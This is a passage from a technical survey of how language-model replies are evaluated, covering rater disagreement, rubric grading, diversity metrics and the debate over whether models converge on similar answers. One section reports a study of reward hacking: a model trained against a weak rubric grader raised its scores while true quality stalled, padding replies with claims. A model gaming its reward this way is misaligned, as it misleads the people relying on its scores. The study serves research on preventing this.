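$$P_{\text{disagree}} = 1 - \frac{\max(C_1, C_2) + 0.5\,C_{\text{tie}}}{C_{\text{total}}}$$

where *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> count the people who prefer each reply and *C*<sub>tie</sub> counts those who find them similar. The 13–12 split scores 0.48. The panel of 25 indifferent people scores 0.50, so the formula ranks complete agreement that two replies are similar as more disagreement than an even split. The "disagreement" pairs are therefore a mixture of contested pairs and pairs that nobody could tell apart.

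The experiment suggests that these models' scores are a rough guide to what people like on average. It can't show whether any model detects disagreement among people, because every comparison uses the average human rating. A judge that matched the average perfectly would give the same score to a divisive reply and a dull one with the same average. GPT-4o is well behind current models, so the exact figures may not hold for newer judges.

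### Written criteria

A rubric replaces "how good is this reply?" with a list of narrower questions. Experts write weighted criteria for each prompt, and a grader, usually a language model, decides whether the reply meets them. OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known example. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical models, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and it scores replies to 5,000 health conversations against physician-written criteria. Leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was still about a third lower.

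Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common way of adding up the criteria:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{weight of wanted features present} + \text{weight of unwanted features absent}}{\text{total weight}}$$

A rubric for a parent's question about a toddler's fever might give 5 points for listing symptoms that need urgent care, 3 for asking the child's age, and 4 for not recommending aspirin. A reply that lists the symptoms but doesn't ask the age or mention aspirin scores 9 out of 12, or 0.75. Unlike a vote, this score comes with reasons, so a doctor who disagrees can dispute a particular criterion. But a reply that only apologized would still get 4 points for not recommending aspirin, and a useful suggestion that the physicians left out of the rubric would get none.

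Rubrics are riskier as training targets than as tests. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model on medical and science questions, rewarding it for meeting rubric criteria. One set of runs used GPT-4o mini as the grader, a cheap model that agreed with a panel of three much stronger models on only 76% to 82% of criteria. The grader's scores rose throughout training, while the panel's scores for the same replies levelled off. At the first check, all three panel models rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the grader had newly credited. By the end, that share was 65%. The grader had usually accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited a claim that the reply only implied, or credited a reply that matched only the general topic. With a better grader, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

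But a better grader can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives figures for what is evidently the same experiment. Under the rubric, the trained model won on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without a rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including some statement, so the model learned to write longer replies packed with claims. Its replies became more complete but less concise, less accurate and worse overall.

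This is the strongest evidence for the objection that developers can over-optimize rubrics, though other models, not people, judged the overall quality. Rubrics can still be useful for training. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench, the one with the stronger grader kept improving to the end, while the one with the weaker grader peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain. But HealthBench is also a rubric, so it may have the same bias toward completeness.

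Two recent proposals are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores replies on a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the model can't tailor them to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. A stronger grader doesn't fix a rubric that lacks a needed criterion, such as one for concision. Random selection can't add the missing criterion either, so repair looks like the better remedy for this failure.

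### Grading the reasoning and leaving the conclusion open

An evaluator can grade a reply to a moral dilemma on its reasoning, regardless of which side it takes. *MoReBench* (2025) does this for 1,000 dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked you an unappealing meal as a sign of care, and you must decide whether to force yourself to eat it. For each dilemma, one of 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 to +3, and a second specialist reviewed them. The criteria cover whether the tested model identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them against one another, reasons clearly, helps the person act, and avoids harmful advice. Another language model checks the criteria, mainly against the reasoning the tested model produces before its final reply. Companies often show only a summary of that reasoning, in which case the summary is graded instead.

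The method is fair only if good arguments for opposite conclusions can score equally well. To test this, experts wrote strong arguments for both sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a statistically significant difference. *MoReBench* cites this as evidence that the rubrics don't favour either side.

But the test can't show that, because the side that went into each set was random for every dilemma. Even if each rubric strongly favoured one side, say eating the meal in one case and breaking a promise in another, the favoured arguments would be divided randomly between the two sets. The opposite biases would cancel, as in the 13–12 problem, and the averages would still come out nearly equal. A better test would measure how large the gap between the two arguments within a dilemma typically is, whichever side scores higher.

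Judging the reasoning also requires a view of what good reasoning is. Claude Opus 4.1 met 32% of the criteria for helping the person act, against 68% for GPT-5. In its reasoning, Claude tended to weigh the considerations and recommend a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. Many people would fault an adviser for this, though some philosophers would consider it the honest response to a real dilemma.

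Length also affects these scores, because a longer text has more chances to meet each criterion. *MoReBench* therefore reports a second score, which is the first multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length in characters. The largest model comes first in four of the five model families on the second score, but in none of them on the first. Neither score is obviously the right one, since a text twice as long needs twice the first score to get the same second score.

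The grader makes mistakes too. The one *MoReBench* uses scored 76 out of 100 against expert labels on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly credited criteria. The most accurate alternative scored 77 and cost about 80 times as much. The experts agreed well but not perfectly on whether a reply met a criterion, so part of the error may come from the labels.

### What people ask for when they can write the criteria

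Experts wrote the rubrics in HealthBench and for the moral dilemmas, but OpenAI has also tried asking the public. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026) describes a dataset built from a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. The prompts were synthetic and deliberately contentious, such as "would universal basic income help the us economy?" Participants saw up to 20 of them. For each one, they ranked four replies and then rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"). They could also write their own criteria, and OpenAI asked them to explain their rankings. After cleaning, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

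The criteria show what people want from a reply, which a ranking can't. On basic income, some criteria call for arguments on both sides so that users can reach their own conclusion, while one calls for the model to "take a clear, one‑sided stance". For a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another calls for Islamic context. A written-in criterion may reflect just one person's view, though, because only the person who wrote it rated it.

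Hitzig and colleagues released the data in two versions. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, including ones that conflict. The core version merges duplicates and keeps at most four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. On basic income, the core version includes the call for balance but not the call for a clear stance. The researchers acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

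To check whether the criteria predict preferences, researchers had 982 people, some returning and some new, rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. When comparing two replies, individuals preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores agreed with the combined ranking of everyone who judged a prompt on about 75% of pairs. The combined ranking is easier to predict because combining removes both careless answers and real differences of opinion.

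Scores from the full and core versions predicted the crowd's ranking about equally well. This doesn't show that the minority criteria add little, because a test against the crowd's ranking will always make minority views look dispensable. The dataset also can't show how often people disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts where they expected disagreement and wrote replies to represent different viewpoints.

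### Is disagreement noise or information?

Many people who build evaluations average the ratings when raters split 13–12, and they have good reasons. Online raters get tired and misread instructions, and Jiang and colleagues told theirs to follow their intuition if unsure. One of their example items asks for a two-sentence advertisement with at most 30 characters per sentence. One reply offers lines of 73 and 60 characters, and the other offers lines of 39 and 33. Both break the limit, but a rater who thinks the longer one follows the request better has made a mistake, and recording that as a different perspective would mislead the developer. Averaging cancels mistakes like this as long as they aren't all in the same direction. It also turns 25 opinions into the decision that a developer needs when only one model can ship.

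Those who want to keep the disagreement can accept all of this and still argue that mistakes explain too little of it. One person may want a clear stance on basic income and another may want both sides, without either having misread anything. Collecting more ratings will only measure that split more precisely. Hitzig and colleagues argue that such prompts may have no single stable target to predict, and that a low score needn't mean the model has failed. They suggest reporting results for subgroups or under different weightings. Averaging can also obscure who benefits, because a model that moves from pleasing the 12 to pleasing the 13 barely improves its average but serves different people.

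Jiang and colleagues take a position between the two. They want models to respect differences in taste, yet they compare every model with the average rating. They reason that two replies liked by different people often have similar average ratings, and a reward model should then score them about equally. This protects variety among replies that are equally popular on average, but it doesn't help a reply that a small group loves and most people dislike.

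Researchers could settle part of the dispute by asking the same people to judge the same pair again a month later. Careless votes would often change, while firm preferences mostly wouldn't. A single vote from each of 25 people can't distinguish the two. Until someone runs this experiment, the type of question is a reasonable guide to why people disagree. Disagreement about a character limit is mostly error, disagreement about a metaphor is mostly taste, and disagreement about death is mostly a difference in values. Even if we know why people disagree, a 13 to 12 vote can't show which side has the better argument.

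Keeping the information doesn't mean a model should copy the split. Suppose users divide 52 to 48 between two replies and each user sees only one. A model that always gives the more popular reply satisfies 52% of them, while one that gives each reply in proportion to its support satisfies 0.52<sup>2</sup> + 0.48<sup>2</sup>, or just over 50%. Knowing about the split helps individual users only if the system uses it another way, such as by asking which kind of answer they want or showing them both.

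## Measuring how varied a set of replies is

We can measure the spread of ten temperatures in degrees, but differences between texts have no natural unit. The stories about Joe and his dog Fido are varied if we compare their plots but identical if we compare the characters' names. When people choose a formula for measuring variety, they often decide which differences count without noticing.

### When a reader has already sorted the replies

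Suppose a model gives ten replies to the prompt about time, and a reader sorts them by what they compare time to. Six use a river, two a thief, one a weaver and one a tide. That makes four groups, but there would also be four if seven replies used a river and one used each of the others. Entropy, which measured the spread of votes earlier, takes the shares into account. With natural logarithms it is *H* = −∑ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of replies in group *i*. With shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.09 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Nats are hard to interpret, so researchers often report *e<sup>H</sup>*, the effective number. Here it is about 2.97, so the replies are about as varied as a set divided evenly among three comparisons.

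Another measure is the chance that two independent draws from these shares give different comparisons:

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2 = 1 - 0.42 = 0.58$$

This also converts to an effective number, 1/0.42, or 2.38. Ecologists, who have long needed to measure the variety of species in a habitat, put all of these counts into one family, the Hill numbers:

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

A higher *q* gives more weight to common groups. For the ten metaphors, *D* is 4 at *q* = 0, 2.97 as *q* approaches 1, and 2.38 at *q* = 2. As *q* grows without limit, *D* approaches 1/0.6, or 1.67, which depends only on the river's share. A low *q* is more useful to a writer looking for one unusual idea, and a high *q* is more useful to a teacher worried about thirty identical metaphors.

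All these numbers depend on how the reader sorts the replies. If the reader groups the tide with "river" because both are moving water, the effective number falls from 2.97 to 2.23. The numbers also depend on the sample size. If the shares above were the model's true probabilities, another ten replies would contain 3.2 different comparisons on average, because the weaver and the tide would each be missing about a third of the time. A count from ten replies can therefore be fairly compared only with other counts from ten.

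### Comparing words

Sorting replies by hand is slow, so many researchers have software compare the words instead. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the most common measure of this kind is

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in the set}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams in the set}}$$

"Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain eight words, five of them distinct, so their distinct-1 score is 0.63. "Time is a river" and "The hours flow like a stream" contain ten words, nine of them distinct, so they score 0.9, although they make nearly the same comparison.

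*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also scores each reply by its word overlap with the other replies in the set. File compression is another way to measure variety, since repetitive text shrinks more.

Measures based on word overlap can miss that differently worded texts describe the same thing, as *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) unintentionally shows. Friedman and Dieng took photographs that five people had each captioned and used word overlap to measure how varied each photograph's captions were. The average score was 4.88 out of 5, which they interpreted as almost completely dissimilar captions, even though the five captions in each set described the same photograph.

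### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. An embedding model produces these lists so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings *x* and *y* are, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The most popular summary of a set is the average over all pairs of different replies:

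$$\bar{c} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(x_i, x_j)$$

Rao's quadratic entropy, or Rao's *Q*, measures average dissimilarity instead:

$$Q = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} d(x_i, x_j), \qquad d = 1 - \cos$$

Rao's *Q* and $\bar{c}$ can each be computed from the other. *Q* also counts each reply paired with itself, so $\bar{c} = 1 - \frac{n}{n-1}Q$. If *d* is 0 for two replies that make the same comparison and 1 for any other pair, *Q* for the ten metaphors is 0.58, the chance computed above.

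Real embeddings are never this clear-cut, because replies to one prompt share a topic and usually a style. Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies to the same prompt typically have a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. If we assign a similarity of 0.7 to different comparisons and 1 to identical ones, the ten metaphors have a mean similarity of 0.81 and a *Q* of only 0.17.

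An average also doesn't show how the scores within a set are distributed. Ten mild rewordings of one idea, with every pair scoring 0.81, would have the same mean as these ten metaphors. Averages are also less sensitive to differences between sets that are already varied. For equal groups with nothing in common, *Q* is 0.5 with two groups, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight, so each doubling adds less than the one before.

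### Counting the directions in which replies differ

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to behave like an effective number without anyone having to sort the replies. The user supplies a similarity function, and software fills an *n* × *n* matrix *K* with the similarity of every pair. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues *λ<sub>i</sub>* of *K*/*n*:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

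Each eigenvalue measures how much of the set lies along one of several independent directions. If similarity is 1 for replies that make the same comparison and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues are the group shares, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, plus six zeros, so the score is again 2.97. The Vendi score also allows partial similarity. If the river and tide comparisons have a similarity of 0.5, the score is 2.81, between the 2.97 for keeping the two groups separate and the 2.23 for merging them. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the idea to the other Hill numbers.

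Effective rank uses the same formula on different eigenvalues. Schaeffer and colleagues subtract the average embedding from every reply and take the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which describes how the replies scatter around that average. They divide each eigenvalue by the total and compute the exponential of the entropy. Their participation ratio uses the same eigenvalues and gives the small ones less weight:

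$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The table applies these measures to the ten metaphors, first with no similarity between different comparisons and then with 0.7.

| Measure | Different comparisons at 0 | Different comparisons at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Rao's *Q* | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Vendi score | 2.97 | 1.85 |
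| Effective rank | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Participation ratio | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The Vendi score drops to 1.85, even though the replies are the same. Even ten completely different metaphors would score only 3.24 if their pairwise similarity were 0.7. Anyone using raw cosine similarity should therefore use the score to rank sets, not to count ideas.

Effective rank and participation ratio depend on the shape of the scatter, not its size, so a set of near-copies can score high on both if the small differences point in many directions. Schaeffer and colleagues found an example when they asked models for metaphors about twelve topics. Time was the least varied topic by Rao's *Q* within each model, but the second most varied by effective rank and the most varied by participation ratio.

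### Sorting replies by meaning automatically

Software can also try to do the reader's job. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which relies on a model that detects entailment, meaning that one text follows from another. The software samples several replies, groups those that entail each other in both directions, and computes the entropy over the groups:

$$P(c) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad SE = -\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c)$$

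*P*(*s* | prompt) is the probability of the whole reply *s*, and *P*(*c*) is the total probability of the replies in group *c*. If those probabilities aren't available, an evaluator can instead use each group's share of the samples, which gives 1.09 nats for the ten metaphors as the reader sorted them.

An entailment model probably wouldn't sort them that way. Researchers use semantic entropy mainly to detect when a model is unsure of a fact, as in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), and it suits short factual answers. "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" entail each other once the question is known. "Time is a river that never turns back" doesn't follow from "Time is a river that carries everything away", so strict entailment would separate the river replies and could push the entropy towards its maximum for ten replies, 2.30 nats. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty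 Quantification* (2025) compares several automatic groupings with a human rater's. Pairwise agreement was roughly 0.8 to 0.9, and grouping by embeddings did about as well as grouping by entailment.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser rule, counting two replies as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names but the same plot therefore does not count as different, while the Joe and Fido stories would, because their plots differ.

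The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, 100 written by the researchers and 1,000 taken from WildChat. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of replies by this rule, trained a small language model on 1,000 of them and kept 100 for testing. To score a model, they draw ten replies to a prompt. Software compares each reply with a random member of every existing group, puts it in the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. The number of groups after *k* replies is distinct<sub>*k*</sub>, which would be 4 for the ten metaphors if the software grouped them as our reader did.

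The maximum is ten, but a perfectly random model wouldn't reach it on every prompt. One prompt asks for a roll of a 20-sided die, and ten rolls of a fair die give 8.0 different numbers on average.

Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 79% on the test pairs in their main text and 71% in an appendix. Errors at this rate can substantially change the number of groups because the software makes many comparisons for each set. If it misjudged one pair in five, at random and in both directions, ten equivalent replies would form about 2.0 groups on average, and ten completely different ones only about 5.5. The models' actual averages range more widely, from 1.76 to 6.74, so the real errors must distort the counts less than random ones would. Still, a difference of a few tenths between two models may come from the classifier.

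A second score, utility<sub>*k*</sub>, adds quality:

$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i\, u_i\, p^{\,i-1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}}$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is a reward model's rating of the quality of reply *i*, from 1 to 10, and *n<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for the first reply in each group and 0 for repeats. The patience *p* is the chance that the user asks for another reply after reading one. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.8, so a user would read five replies on average if there were no limit.

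Later replies count for less, so the utility depends on the order of the replies. If all ten metaphors have a quality of 8 and the first four use different comparisons, the utility is 5.29. If the six river metaphors come first and the two thief metaphors next, it is 2.80. The utility for a single prompt is therefore noisy, and it is meaningful only as an average over many prompts.

### How unusual an answer is

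Parikh avoids the problem of grouping by asking for one-word answers, which software can match exactly. The main score in the census, answer-choice surprisal, compares each model with all the others, which Parikh calls the field:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{count}(a) + 1}{N + V}$$

Count(*a*) is how often the other models gave answer *a*, *N* is the total number of answers they gave, and *V* is the number of different answers across all models, including the one being scored. A model's score is the average over its answers. Each additional bit means the model's answers are half as likely to come from the other models.

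If the ten metaphors were the field, a new model that answered "river" would score −log<sub>2</sub>(7/14), or 1 bit. "Tide" would score 2.81 bits, and "tiger" would score −log<sub>2</sub>(1/15), or 3.91 bits. Without the added 1, an answer not in the field would have an infinite score.

Surprisal measures how unusual a model's answers are, not how varied they are. Asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 said "gouda" in all eight runs, while the field's usual answer was "cheddar". Those answers score high on surprisal but have no variety. Parikh therefore also reports self-distinctness, the number of different answers divided by the number of samples. For the ten metaphors it is 0.4.

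### Why the measures disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, use an older scheme with three components: variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. The ten metaphors fall into four categories, with poor balance because so many are rivers, and their disparity depends partly on how different a tide is from a river. Adding a fifth kind of comparison would increase variety, replacing two rivers with thieves would improve balance, and replacing the tide with a dumbwaiter would increase disparity.

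Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures by changing one component at a time in sets of 10,000 items. None responded to only one component. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did well on artificial data, but its average rank correlation with the true order fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia. Su and colleagues advise against using it. Graph entropy did best overall, with a correlation of 0.88 on the Wikipedia sentences, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. But sentences drawn from up to 50 encyclopedia topics differ far more than ten answers to one prompt, so this ranking of measures may not hold for sets of replies.

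The measures also differ in how much they depend on wording. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, found a correlation of −0.14 between the variety of models' vocabulary and the variety of their meanings, so one barely predicts the other. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports that semantic entropy correlates inconsistently with measures based on wording, and attributes this to the measures capturing different things.

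*GENIE* (2026) tests the difference directly on stories. A language model either changed one feature of a story, such as its plot or setting, or paraphrased the whole story without changing its content. A measure of content should change after the first kind of edit but not the second. The table shows how much each measure changed, in standard deviations.

| Measure | New plot | New setting | Paraphrase only |
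|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance from other stories | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Compression ratio | 0.01 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| GENIE | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

Paraphrasing a story changed cosine distance twice as much as giving it a new plot did. The NoveltyBench classifier did even worse, though Zhang and colleagues built it for short replies. GENIE's own measure is based on questions about each story, such as where it takes place. A model judges how much the answers differ from those for other stories. Each feature gets a separate score, so a user can see that a story has an unusual setting but an ordinary plot. The measure did well partly because the edits changed the features it scores.

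*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares judgments by a language model, embedding distances and *n*-gram measures. All three largely agree on which generation methods give more varied replies, but they agree less about individual sets of ten replies. The *n*-gram measures come close to their maximum when the language model's score is still only 2 or 3 out of 5, so they can't distinguish a moderately varied set from a very varied one.

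Embeddings contain information about variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that the best cut-off on a sentence-embedding score correctly sorts 90% of the sets in one part of McDiv, a collection of text sets that people have labelled as more or less varied. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that embeddings do worse on McDiv sets that hold variety of wording constant, so some of their success comes from wording.

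### Within a model, between models and in the pool

When replies come from several models, a single number for the whole collection doesn't show which model gave which reply. Ecologists have the same problem with forests. A forest's list of fifty species would be the same whether every plot held all fifty or each plot held only one. They therefore measure variety within plots (alpha diversity), between plots (beta diversity) and across the whole forest (gamma diversity). Schaeffer and colleagues apply these three scales to models.

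For Rao's *Q*, the within-model figure is the average of each model's own *Q*. The pooled figure is the *Q* of all replies together. The between-model figure measures how far the models' average embeddings *μ<sub>m</sub>* lie from the overall average *μ̄*, for *M* models:

$$Q_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \mu_m - \bar{\mu} \rVert^2, \qquad Q_{\text{pooled}} = Q_{\text{within}} + Q_{\text{between}}$$

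The sum is exact if every model contributes the same number of replies and all embeddings have length 1. Suppose that our ten metaphors came from two models with five replies each, and that different comparisons have a similarity of 0.

| Model A | Model B | Within | Between | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rivers, thief, weaver | 3 rivers, thief, tide | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 5 rivers | river, 2 thieves, weaver, tide | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

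In the first row, a user gains almost nothing by asking both models instead of asking one of them several times. In the second, someone who uses only model A will see only rivers, so switching models would help a great deal. The claim that models form a "hivemind" requires low variety both within models and between them, and a pooled figure can't establish either one separately.

Published figures don't always add up this way. Schaeffer and colleagues rescale each model's average to length 1 before computing the between-model figure they plot, so their values of 0.191 within models and 0.184 between models don't sum to the pooled 0.341. Effective ranks don't add up at all, because pooling can add directions that no single model covers.

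Some studies instead measure variety across replies to different inputs. Guo and colleagues collected one reply to each of 10,000 inputs per task and measured how varied the whole collection was. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt could still score well on this test, because the inputs vary.

### Common errors and how to catch them

Length distorts most of these measures. Distinct-*n* falls as texts get longer, because common words such as "the" keep coming back. *Beyond Surface Alignment* uses a correction that divides the number of different *n*-grams by the number expected if *N* of them were drawn at random from *V* possible ones:

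$$\text{adjusted distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{N}\right)}$$

But the correction treats every word as equally likely, so it greatly underestimates how often words repeat. For ten 300-word replies and a vocabulary of 100,000, it raises distinct-1 by only about 1.5% and barely changes distinct-2. Guo and colleagues use a simpler remedy and draw 40,000 *n*-grams from every collection before comparing them. With embeddings, an evaluator can check whether longer replies also score higher. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this for reworded prompts, the wording with the largest gain in variety had the shortest replies, so length couldn't explain the gain.

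Differences in formatting can also be mistaken for differences in content. In a pilot with free-form answers, an embedding measure ranked ernie-4.5 as the clearest outlier in Parikh's panel. Parikh read the model's replies and found that they stood out for their wordiness and formatting. When it had to answer in one word, the model was more conventional than most, and none of its answers were unique to it. Lists cause a similar problem. Across all the time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, the effective number of comparisons is 6.23, but among replies that give only one metaphor it is 1.86. Researchers can address this by requesting a fixed format or analysing lists separately.

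A fixed format can change the answers, so its effect also needs checking. When Parikh repeated the prompts without the one-word limit, oak made up 95% of the tree answers, compared with 94% with the limit. But the most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh.

Nonsense also scores as varied, because a string of random words resembles nothing else in the set. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high Vendi score. In GENIE's experiments, an automatic scorer removed incoherent stories before the comparison. Evaluators who do this should report how many replies they removed from each model, since a model that produces a lot of nonsense would otherwise look better than it is. They can also add a few scrambled replies to a set to see how much the score rises.

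Results can change with the embedding model. Su and colleagues found that mean pairwise distance responded weakly to balance with one embedding model and strongly with another. Similarity thresholds also don't transfer between embedding models. For the same metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the mean similarity between replies from the same language model was 0.805 with OpenAI's embeddings and 0.831 with Google's, and they caution that the two scales aren't comparable. Repeating the analysis with a second embedding model shows whether the ranking holds, but both embedding models could make the same errors, so some results also need to be compared with labels based on the text. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the ideas in replies to 15 prompts. When they compared a pair of replies that shared an idea with a pair that didn't, the pair that shared an idea had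 the higher cosine similarity only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Plots are persuasive and easy to misread. Embeddings have at least hundreds of dimensions, and researchers often reduce them to two with principal component analysis, which keeps the two directions with the most variance. In the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, those two directions held only 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model. A plot can mislead even when it keeps most of the variance. If our four comparisons are equally far apart, the best two-dimensional plot of the ten metaphors keeps 83% of the variance but puts the weaver and the tide on the same point, so a viewer would count three groups instead of four. Researchers should report how much variance a plot keeps, and they should base any claim about the number of groups on the full embeddings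 or on reading the replies.

Even a correct measure of variety doesn't show whether the replies are any good. On NoveltyBench, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the most distinct replies, 6.74 out of ten, but a utility of only 2.81. Gemma 2 2B had fewer distinct replies, 5.66, but a much higher utility, 4.63. Reporting both scores shows this difference, but utility depends on a reward model's score for each reply. The reward models that Jiang and colleagues tested matched human ratings only loosely, so anyone choosing a model by its utility should first have people read a sample of the replies.

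## Do language models converge on the same answers?

If thirty pupils ask one chatbot for a metaphor about time, most will get one about a river. Sending each pupil to a different chatbot would add variety only if the chatbots tend to give different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, first published in October 2025, Jiang and colleagues argue that models' answers are strikingly similar. Critics have reproduced the paper's central measurement but dispute what it means.

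### The original result

Jiang and colleagues studied more than 70 models and gave detailed results for 25. They asked each model for 50 replies to each of 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat. To measure how similar a model's replies to a prompt were, they averaged the cosine similarity of the embeddings over all 1,225 pairs of replies. The average was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and prompt. When the two replies came from different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the models. Replies to unrelated prompts usually score between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also produced some passages that matched word for word.

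On average, two replies from one model are more alike than replies from two different models, although Jiang and colleagues found exceptions on some prompts. Readers could take the abstract to mean the opposite, because it reports repetition within a model "and more so" similarity between models.

A second test pooled the 1,250 replies that 25 models gave to each prompt, picked out the 50 replies most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. The 50 replies came from about eight models on average, and from more than ten for some prompts. If every model had its own distinctive way of answering, all 50 would have come from a single model.

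### How alike are replies with different ideas?

Schaeffer and colleagues published their reanalysis in September 2026. They collected new replies from 15 mostly newer models and also used replies that the original researchers shared from 43 of the original models. When the newer models wrote metaphors on twelve topics, replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so there is no sign that this similarity, if it is a problem, has been fixed in newer models.

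Their main objection is to the comparison with unrelated prompts. One such pair consists of a blurb for an invented religion and a reply about doubling the oxygen in the air. Two replies to the same prompt share a topic, a language and usually a format, so they will be far more similar than this pair even if they express quite different ideas. A fairer baseline is the similarity of two replies to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor.

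Schaeffer and colleagues estimated this value in two ways. For 15 prompts, a language model read 100 replies to each prompt and labelled each reply's core idea. For 50 prompts, software grouped the replies by their embeddings. The table compares the results with the share of same-model pairs that Jiang and colleagues found above each threshold when they used a sampling method meant to increase variety. With ordinary sampling, the shares were at least as high.

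| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (embedding groups) | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, same model | – | 81% | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two replies share an idea. The low end of the between-model range, 0.71, is no higher than the usual similarity of replies with different ideas. But same-model pairs exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as different-idea pairs, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this difference is real.

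The table also allows a rough estimate of how much repetition of ideas is left. Let *q* be the share of same-model pairs that express the same idea. At most 54% or 61% of the different-idea pairs score above 0.7. Even if every same-idea pair does, reaching 81% overall requires *q* + 0.54(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.81, which gives *q* ≥ 0.59, or *q* ≥ 0.51 with the higher figure. At least half of the pairs would therefore have to share an idea, which is roughly what happens when a model's most common idea makes up 70% to 75% of its replies.

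This estimate assumes that two replies with different ideas are about as similar when they come from one model as when they come from the pool of many models. If each model has a recognizable style, its replies will be more alike whatever they say, and the true share could be lower. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style adds almost nothing to similarity when the prompts differ (0.111 for pairs from one model and 0.109 for pairs from two), but they couldn't rule out an effect within a topic. The reference value also depends on how finely the labels divide ideas. If they separate near-duplicates, replies labeled as different will look very similar.

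### One river, not two clusters

The paper's best-known illustration plots metaphors for time from 25 models. In the text that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, the metaphors "form just two primary clusters", one about rivers and one about weavers.

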